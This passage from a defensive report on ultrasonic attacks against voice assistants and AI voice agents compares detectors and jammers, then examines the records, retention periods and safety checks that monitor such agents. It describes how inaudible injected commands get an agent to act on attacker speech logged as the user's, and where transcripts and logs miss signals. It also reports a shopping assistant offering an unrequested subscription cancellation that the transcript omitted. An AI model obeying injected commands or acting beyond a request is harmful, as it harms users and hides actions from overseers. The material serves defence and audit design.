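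This last result isn't a full test of LipRead, because Ning and colleagues combined the features into their own single score and were comparing it with a rival product. But two teams found the same weakness on different phones, so a manufacturer would need to test and probably adjust the detector for each model.

Filtering can remove this evidence too. EarArray's software discards everything below 50 Hz to reduce noise, which would also remove the residue that LipRead needs. A device that used both methods would have to run LipRead on the recording before EarArray filtered it.

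### EarArray

EarArray avoids dependence on how one microphone distorts sound by comparing the recordings from several. Sound bends easily around objects smaller than its wavelength, which is the speed of sound divided by the frequency:

- At 500 Hz: 343 ÷ 500 ≈ 69 cm
- At 25 kHz: 343 ÷ 25,000 ≈ 1.4 cm

A smart speaker about 10 cm wide is small compared with the wavelength of ordinary speech and large compared with that of ultrasound. Speech therefore reaches all its microphones at similar strength, while ultrasound is strong on the side facing the source and weak on the far side. Ultrasound also fades faster in air than speech does.

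The ultrasound becomes speech only when it reaches each microphone, so the injected speech is louder in recordings from microphones that receive stronger ultrasound. The squared term in the microphones' response increases these differences in loudness, which remain as evidence after the low-pass filter removes the ultrasound.

EarArray measures the strength of the speech in each recording and calculates three values: the difference between the highest and lowest strengths, the standard deviation of the strengths, and how closely the two most different recordings match in frequency content. A simple classifier then uses these values to classify the command as coming from a person or an ultrasonic source. The system can also estimate the attacker's direction based on which microphone has the strongest signal.

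Zhang, Ji and colleagues built two prototypes. One was a cylinder about the size of a smart speaker, with one microphone on top and four around the side. The other was the size of a phone and had three microphones. They recorded 25 volunteers speaking five commands each, and also used synthetic speech. They played the commands as ordinary sound and on three ultrasonic frequencies, at distances from 30 cm to 3 m and from many angles.

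The cylinder classified about 99% of commands correctly, and distance made little difference. The phone prototype's accuracy stayed above 96.8% but varied slightly with angle, perhaps because the three microphones received more similar signals from some directions. The cylinder identified the attacker's direction to the nearest quarter circle at least 97.89% of the time.

The system detected a slightly smaller share of attacks when there was loud background noise. It also did worse when the team deliberately tried to make the sound more even around the device. In the hardest case, it detected 85.7% of attacks. One of the cylinder's microphones was less sensitive than the others at some frequencies, which affected a few results. The method therefore depends partly on the hardware, since mismatched microphones can create or hide the differences it measures.

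The larger problem is that EarArray needs separate recordings from at least three microphones. Most of the phones the team surveyed had enough microphones, facing different directions, but neither iPhones nor Android phones let an ordinary app record from each one separately. The smart speakers had two to seven microphones, all on the flat top, whereas four of the prototype's five faced outwards. For these reasons, the team could not test EarArray on a commercial device. A manufacturer could install it as a software update on some phones, but might need to move the microphones on its smart speakers.

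Ning and colleagues object that software detectors require the device to disable its voice assistant after an alarm. Frequent false alarms would then be especially annoying, and a persistent attacker could leave the owner without an assistant. But EarArray only has to reject the suspicious command, so the assistant could remain available. An AI agent could also be protected by separating the voices in a recording, a check that doesn't depend on how the attacker produced the second voice.

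### Detecting and jamming a transmission

EarArray and LipRead protect a device from injected commands, but they would not stop a compromised computer from sending data to a phone across the room. To block such transmissions, Cohen, Raz and colleagues built a separate device that listens for near-ultrasonic signals and drowns them out. They describe it in *The Ultrasonic Jammer*, a preprint released in April 2026.

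The test system had three laptops. One sent the word "test" in Morse code at about 20 kHz, and a second recorded and decoded it through an external microphone. The third was the jammer, which had its own microphone, amplifier and loudspeaker. Its software calculated the power at each frequency over time and searched for strong peaks. When it detected a transmission, it played a series of louder pulses in the same band.

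Whether jamming works depends on how strongly the receiver picks up the message compared with the interference. Engineers express this as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels:

ratio = 10 × log₁₀(signal power ÷ noise power)

At a signal-to-interference ratio of 0 decibels, the signal and the interference are equally strong, and a negative ratio means the interference is stronger. The ratio depends on how loud each is at the receiver, so the jammer's position matters as much as its power.

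Without the jammer, the receiver could pick up messages from about 20 m away, though errors increased with distance. Cohen and colleagues then placed the sender and receiver 5, 10 and 15 m apart in a classroom, with the jammer halfway between them. The receiver failed to decode the word at all three distances, and the researchers concluded that distance did not limit the jammer.

That conclusion is too broad, because the jammer was always half as far from the receiver as the sender was. In open air, being that much closer gives the jammer an advantage of roughly 6 decibels, in addition to its greater volume. A jammer on the far side of the room might have failed.

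In a second test, the team moved the sender and receiver outside the classroom, about 2 m apart, and left the jammer inside, 5 to 7 m away. The jammer still blocked the message with the door open. The researchers repeated the test with the door closed but do not state in the text whether the message got through. In a third test, the jammer worked with the receiver at three angles, about 2.5 m away.

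Cohen and colleagues also tested barriers without the jammer. Metal and glass blocked the signal completely, while a wooden door interfered with it but did not reliably stop it. Whether lockers outside a closed room keep phones out of range therefore depends partly on the door's material. The team recommends metal doors, glass walls and acoustic sealing for sensitive rooms.

The evidence that the jammer works is limited. The tests used one short word and a simple code, and the paper reports no success rate over repeated trials. A system designed to cope with noise might be harder to jam. The paper also gives no false positive rate. Software that searches for strong peaks would have no obvious way to tell stolen data from a Webex token or an ultrasonic sensor's signal, and every false alarm would make the device emit loud ultrasound.

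Cohen and colleagues also don't report how quickly their jammer responds. It starts only after it detects a signal, so if it took a second to respond, a whole 128-bit key could already have reached the receiver.

In the MOSQUITO study, Guri and colleagues note that a monitor far from the sender may miss a transmission. A large office might therefore need several monitors, each with a threshold low enough to detect faint signals but high enough not to react to every burst of high-frequency noise.

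### Side effects of jamming

A site could avoid the delay by jamming constantly, but this would expose people and equipment to much more ultrasound. Guri and colleagues consider noise emitters a general solution, but one that is hard to deploy because of the noise they generate. Guri warns in the SmartAttack paper that jamming could interfere with medical and industrial sensors that use ultrasound. A hospital or factory would need to check its equipment before installing a jammer.

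Some jammers target microphones in general instead of data tones. They play ultrasonic noise that distortion in the microphone turns into audible noise, which covers any speech in the recording. Injected commands rely on the same distortion. *SUAD* proposes a more selective version, in which a protective ultrasonic signal makes the injected command hard for the assistant to recognise. This signal has to work without advance knowledge of the attack's start time or frequency.

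People may hear a jammer that is supposed to be silent. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Ultrasonic Microphone Jammer* (2019) examined a $750 commercial jammer and one that the researchers built. The commercial jammer operated at 24 kHz, but its ultrasonic loudspeakers also leaked disturbing audible sounds at lower frequencies. The researchers' jammer operated at 25 kHz and was inaudible.

Zhang, Ji and colleagues object to defences that emit ultrasound constantly, saying the exposure can cause hearing loss, nausea and headaches and can drive away cats and dogs. They cite a study of workers and a 1982 World Health Organization report. That evidence justifies caution, but it doesn't show how a small jammer would affect someone sitting nearby, which would depend on the loudness, frequency and length of exposure.

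Hearing aids are another possible problem because they contain microphones, through which a jammer's ultrasonic noise could in principle become audible to the wearer. None of these studies tested hearing aids or gives a safe sound level for a jammer. Cohen and colleagues don't report how loud their jammer was, so nobody can compare it with an exposure guideline. They recommend jammers for security institutions without discussing whether the law limits their use. An organisation would have to settle the safety and legal questions before using a jammer in an occupied room.

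These drawbacks make jamming hard to justify in a home or ordinary office, where a filter or a permission setting can often do the same job silently. Jamming makes more sense in a small, sensitive room where staff already leave their devices outside and there are few legitimate ultrasonic signals.

| Defence | Channel it stops | Hardware needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-pass filter on the sender | Near-ultrasonic data from that computer | A filter on the loudspeaker, or only software for a driver | Malware may disable a software filter |
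| Filter in front of the microphone (MetaGuardian) | Injected commands | A printed attachment that fits the device | Bulky, and may block useful ultrasonic features |
| SoniControl | Beacons and other near-ultrasonic data | An Android phone | A louder sender can drown out its noise, and it cannot tell welcome signals from unwelcome ones |
| Distortion detector (LipRead) | Injected commands | The device's existing microphone | Accuracy varies between phone models |
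| EarArray | Injected commands | At least three suitably placed microphones with separate recordings | No test on a commercial device |
| Detection and jamming (2026) | Near-ultrasonic leaks between devices | A separate microphone, amplifier, loudspeaker and computer | Unknown false positive rate, response time and safe sound level |

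## What monitors of voice agents can and cannot see

Detectors such as LipRead and SoniControl examine sound as a device records it. Someone investigating what a voice agent did last week has to rely on the records that its operator and provider kept. A voice agent can leave four kinds of record:

- the sound as the microphone recorded it
- the audio that remains after software filters, resamples or compresses it
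- the transcript
- the log of actions, such as sending a message or unlocking a door

A signal can appear in one of these and be missing from another.

### From the microphone to the action log

Voice services work with a reduced version of the audio, so the original recording is usually lost unless an app saves it on the device. Google's *Live API capabilities guide* tells developers to send audio sampled at 16 kHz. OpenAI's *Control a GPT-Live session from your server* says a developer's server can receive a copy of the conversation at 24 kHz. Both sampling rates are too low to keep near-ultrasound.

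Stored audio also doesn't prove what the model processed. OpenAI gives this warning about the server's copy, which it makes before applying any muting. OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions* explains that developers who turn on session storage can download a stereo file with the incoming sound on the left and the agent's speech on the right. The separate channels make it easier to find a faint noise from the room that the agent's voice might otherwise cover.

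The transcript is less reliable. OpenAI's Realtime models process sound directly, while a separate speech recognition model transcribes the user's words. The voice model never receives this transcript, and OpenAI's *Realtime* reference tells developers to treat it as "a rough guide". The two models can interpret the same sound differently, so the agent may act on words missing from the transcript. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Voice* help page warns that transcripts may be wrong when there is overlapping speech or background noise. An injected command that plays while the user is talking creates both conditions.

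Transcripts can also omit some of the agent's own words. In a forum post titled *Bug Report*, a developer described a June 2026 session in which a shopping assistant listed six protection plans and then offered to cancel the customer's subscription. It also gave an expiry date that nobody had mentioned. The transcript stopped mid-sentence before the offer, and the software gave no warning. A reviewer reading the transcript would have seen an ordinary conversation about plans. The developer reported seeing this problem two or three times in about two weeks, though this is one person's unconfirmed account.

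The action log is usually more exact. A Realtime session can record each tool's name, the inputs the model gave it, the tool's reply and any request for approval. For GPT-Live, OpenAI makes the developer's application responsible for permissions, confirmations and business records, so the quality of the log depends on the developer. The log shows what the agent asked a tool to do, but not whose voice prompted the request. Realtime records incoming audio as a message from the "user", whoever produced it.

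### How long OpenAI and Google keep records

The periods below come from the ChatGPT help page, OpenAI's data controls for developers, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and Google's *Abuse monitoring* page for its developer service.

| Service | Audio | Text |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Voice, Live and Advanced modes | 30 days | In the user's chat history |
| ChatGPT Voice, Standard mode | Deleted after transcription | In the user's chat history |
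| GPT-Live for developers | Not stored by default, 30 days if switched on | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs |
| Gemini app, saving activity | 18 months by default | 18 months by default |
| Gemini app, not saving activity | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Gemini API | Not specified | 55 days in abuse-monitoring logs |

ChatGPT's Standard mode deletes the audio even if transcription fails, which could leave no record of what the user said, although users can choose to share audio for training. Google keeps chats that human reviewers have examined for up to three years, even if the user deletes them. OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs may contain prompts, responses and the results of automated checks, but OpenAI doesn't specify whether logs of voice sessions include audio. Business customers approved for zero data retention can keep their content out of these logs, but they then can't download session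 recordings.

For Google Cloud customers, Google runs automated checks when they use most of its own models and may then log suspicious prompts for up to 90 days. Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt from this logging by default.

Other companies handle recordings very differently. AssemblyAI, which sells voice agents to developers, records every session, according to its *Recordings & transcripts*. In *Is Duck.ai voice chat and dictation private?*, DuckDuckGo promises that neither it nor OpenAI, which supplies the model, stores audio after a chat ends. ChatGPT's meeting recorder for workplaces deletes the audio immediately after transcription but keeps the transcript for as long as the employer chooses, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise compliance information for ChatGPT record mode*.

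These periods determine whether anyone can investigate a complaint. If an injected command makes a payment and the victim notices it on a bank statement 35 days later, ChatGPT will normally have deleted the audio, leaving only a transcript in which the attacker's words look like the victim's. Similarly, OpenAI's compliance logs for businesses expire after 30 days unless the customer downloads them.

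### What the automated checks read

OpenAI checks GPT-Live's input and output during the conversation. If a check finds something unsafe, the system can redirect or interrupt the agent, play a spoken safety message or end the call. OpenAI doesn't explain whether these checks analyse the sound itself, a transcript or both.

Developers can add their own checks, and OpenAI's guide suggests having a small, fast model read the transcript as it arrives. Actions that need approval should wait until the check passes and stay blocked if it fails or takes too long. A check that reads only text can't detect data tones, and it will treat an injected request as the user's. It can still stop a request that breaks the application's rules, whoever made it.

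OpenAI's published tests of GPT-Live from July 2026 mainly measure whether the model's answers are safe. On difficult synthetic prompts, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.97 for illicit behaviour, compared with 0.63 for the earlier voice model, and 0.98 for self-harm, compared with 0.72. In tests using recordings from users who had agreed to share them, the score for illicit behaviour rose from 0.74 to 0.97. The score for emotional reliance fell from 0.88 to 0.82, but this drop was not statistically significant.

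Those scores are weak evidence of how a model handles hidden instructions. A request to share a calendar is harmless if it comes from the calendar's owner, so a model could score perfectly and still obey an attacker who made the same request. OpenAI also transcribed the users' recordings before generating and grading the answers, so that set of tests may not measure how a model reacts to anything missing from the transcript.

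Internal and external testers also tried to make GPT-Live misbehave. Their tests included "audio-specific perturbations", meaning deliberate changes to the sound, but OpenAI doesn't describe the changes or give separate results for them. The testers worked without the system-level protections, so their findings concern the model's training and not the live checks. OpenAI gives no detection rate or false positive rate for those checks.

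Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026) describes automated tests, specialist reviews and safety policies on subjects such as harassment and dangerous instructions. It also reports results on a sound recognition test, which measures ability rather than resistance to attack. Neither company's document mentions a test with ultrasonic signals. The Google document dates from March, and its results don't describe Google's latest voice models. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists a newer document for Gemini 3.8 Audio, updated in September 2026.

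Outside researchers have tested inaudible commands. The 2025 MetaGuardian experiments tested a filter on phones and smart speakers, and the 2026 AudioAgentSecurity benchmark measured how often models obeyed simulated attacks. Neither measured the providers' live checks separately. No public evaluation appears to have tested whether those checks detect an ultrasonic signal or the speech it leaves in a recording.

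### Four signals and the records they leave

The table shows what the records capture for one example of each arrangement. "Documented" means a published experiment or technical document supports the entry. "Inferred" means the entry follows from how the systems work, but nobody appears to have tested it on a current voice agent.

| Signal | At the microphone | In audio stored at 16 or 24 kHz | In the transcript | In the action log |
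|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beacon at 19 kHz | Present on many phones (documented) | Absent after proper filtering (inferred) | Absent (inferred) | Absent (inferred) |
| Near-ultrasonic leak by other software | Present only if the agent is listening nearby (inferred) | Absent after proper filtering (inferred) | Absent (inferred) | Absent (inferred) |
| Injected command | Turned into speech by distortion (documented) | Present as speech (documented for older assistants, inferred for current agents) | Ordinary words under the user's name (inferred) | Present if the agent obeys, and looks like a normal request (inferred) |
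| Audible data tones | Present (documented) | Largely intact unless compression damages them (inferred) | Missing or garbled (inferred) | Only the decision to switch, if a tool carries it out (inferred) |

The beacon disappears because of the documented sampling rates. If software reduced the recording to 24 kHz without filtering it first, the 19 kHz tone would appear as a false tone at 5 kHz (24 − 19). A reviewer who finds an unexplained steady tone should therefore check how the software converted the audio before searching the room for a transmitter. The tracking app that detects the beacon has its own access to the microphone, so its reports never pass through the voice agent.

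Malware on a laptop could leak data during a conversation with a voice agent without leaving a trace in the agent's logs. The malware doesn't need the agent's tools, and the agent's half of a GPT-Live recording contains only the agent's speech, not everything the loudspeaker plays. An empty agent log is therefore no evidence against a leak. To check for one, an investigator would need to know which programs used the laptop's audio hardware, or have a recording from a separate monitor in the room.

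An injected command leaves the most evidence but is the easiest to misread. Zhang and colleagues could play back commands that devices had logged during the DolphinAttack tests, so the sound can survive in storage. A reviewer sees a plausible request followed by a matching action, and may have no reason to suspect it until the owner denies making the request. The owner may also learn of the command too late. ChatGPT adds the full transcript to the chat after a voice conversation, although the agent's replies appear on screen during a Live conversation. Ling and colleagues point out that users typically can't see a record of a spoken request before the system acts.

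Data tones can look like silence in a transcript. ggwave's audible tones reach about 6.3 kHz, which both providers' audio formats can carry, but OpenAI sends transcript text only for periods that contain words. It warns developers that a gap in the transcript doesn't prove that the caller was silent. A minute of chirping might therefore appear as a gap, or the speech recogniser might turn some of it into nonsense words. If the agents switched to tones as GibberLink's did, the provider's recording would probably end before the tones began, and only a separate recording of the call or the room would contain them.

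### Measures for high-risk uses

An operator whose agent can move money or open doors could save the original audio before any conversion. At 48 kHz with 16 bits per measurement, one microphone produces:

48,000 × 16 = 768,000 bits per second

The recording would take up about 346 megabytes an hour, which most organisations can afford to store. It would preserve near-ultrasonic beacons and leaks, along with any low-frequency traces that LipRead uses for detection. It would not contain the original ultrasound from an attack at 25 kHz, which is just above the highest frequency its sampling rate can capture. To store less, the device could keep the last few minutes in a temporary buffer and save them only when the agent takes a consequential action or a detector raises an alarm.

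Software can also compare the audio with the transcript and flag several seconds of loud sound without any text, which someone should then listen to. Some of OpenAI's transcription models can return a confidence score for each piece of text, and one returns the languages it detected. A sudden drop in confidence might indicate distorted speech, and an unexpected language might indicate the foreign-language attacks that often fooled agents in the 2026 tests. Hold music, alarms and bilingual families would trigger the same flags, so it is better to respond to a flag by requesting a review or a confirmation than by blocking the user.

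Matching commands to speakers is harder. One of OpenAI's transcription models labels different speakers, which could show that the voice asking to disarm the alarm was not the one asking about the weather. The labels don't identify anyone, and a voice clone might get the same label as the voice it copies, so they would be useful in an investigation but weak grounds for approving a payment. OpenAI says its Live mode is designed mainly for conversations with one person and may respond when people are talking to each other.

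Confirmation on a second channel is stronger because it doesn't depend on detecting the attack. When an action in ChatGPT's Live mode needs approval, the user has to review it on screen and can't approve it by voice. An injected spoken "yes" should therefore fail, although OpenAI has published no test of this. The protection covers only actions that require approval, and it works only if people read the request. They are more likely to notice a problem if the screen shows the recipient and the amount than if it only asks them to continue.

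The approval should also leave a useful record. For tools connected through MCP, a Realtime approval record contains the request's identifier, the decision and an optional reason. It has no separate field for who approved the action or on which device, so an operator that wants those details has to store them itself.

On-screen confirmation makes a voice agent much less useful to someone who is driving or can't see a screen. A physical button might work for some of these users, and others could postpone risky actions until they reach a trusted device. Confirmation also doesn't stop beacons or leaks, because neither requires the agent to act.

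### The privacy cost of keeping audio

A stored recording can reveal more than the command under investigation. A home device may record children, visitors, medical conversations and arguments, and an office device may record colleagues who never chose to use it. Google tells Gemini users to get permission before recording other people in a Live chat. DuckDuckGo warns that a voice can also be a biometric identifier, a physical trait that can identify someone.

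EU and UK data-protection law requires a company to have a legal basis for processing personal data. Google says it relies on its contract with the user when providing the Gemini service, and on legitimate interests when detecting fraud, abuse and security risks. It says it relies on consent for Voice Match and for using audio recordings to improve its services.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. Storing every conversation indefinitely in case of an attack would be hard to reconcile with those rules, but saving the two minutes before a large payment would be easier to defend. The GDPR gives extra protection to biometric data used to identify people, so matching a command to a stored voiceprint needs a stronger justification than checking for a second voice.

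European regulators doubt that employees can freely consent to monitoring at work, because they may feel unable to refuse. An employer would usually need another legal basis and have to tell people about the recording.

The US federal Wiretap Act generally allows a recording if one participant consents, but California and several other states require everyone's consent for confidential conversations. A voice agent that overhears two visitors may not have consent from either. Illinois requires companies to get written permission before collecting a voiceprint, which could affect any defence that checks who is speaking.

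AI companies disagree about how much data they need for safety monitoring. In August 2026, OpenAI previewed a system meant to find patterns of misuse without keeping business customers' data, while Anthropic required 30-day data retention for business use of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI's system would send the company only a narrow safety signal.

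A voice device could similarly analyse the original sound locally and store only a short result, such as the time, frequency and length of a suspicious tone. That would protect conversations, but nobody could later check whether the tone came from an attacker or a faulty light fitting.

For a typical home assistant, on-screen confirmation offers more protection than a large archive of recordings and intrudes much less on privacy. A company whose agent makes payments has a stronger case for keeping short clips of original audio, with strict limits on who can listen. It would also need to keep the clips longer than 30 days if customers usually discover fraud from a monthly statement.
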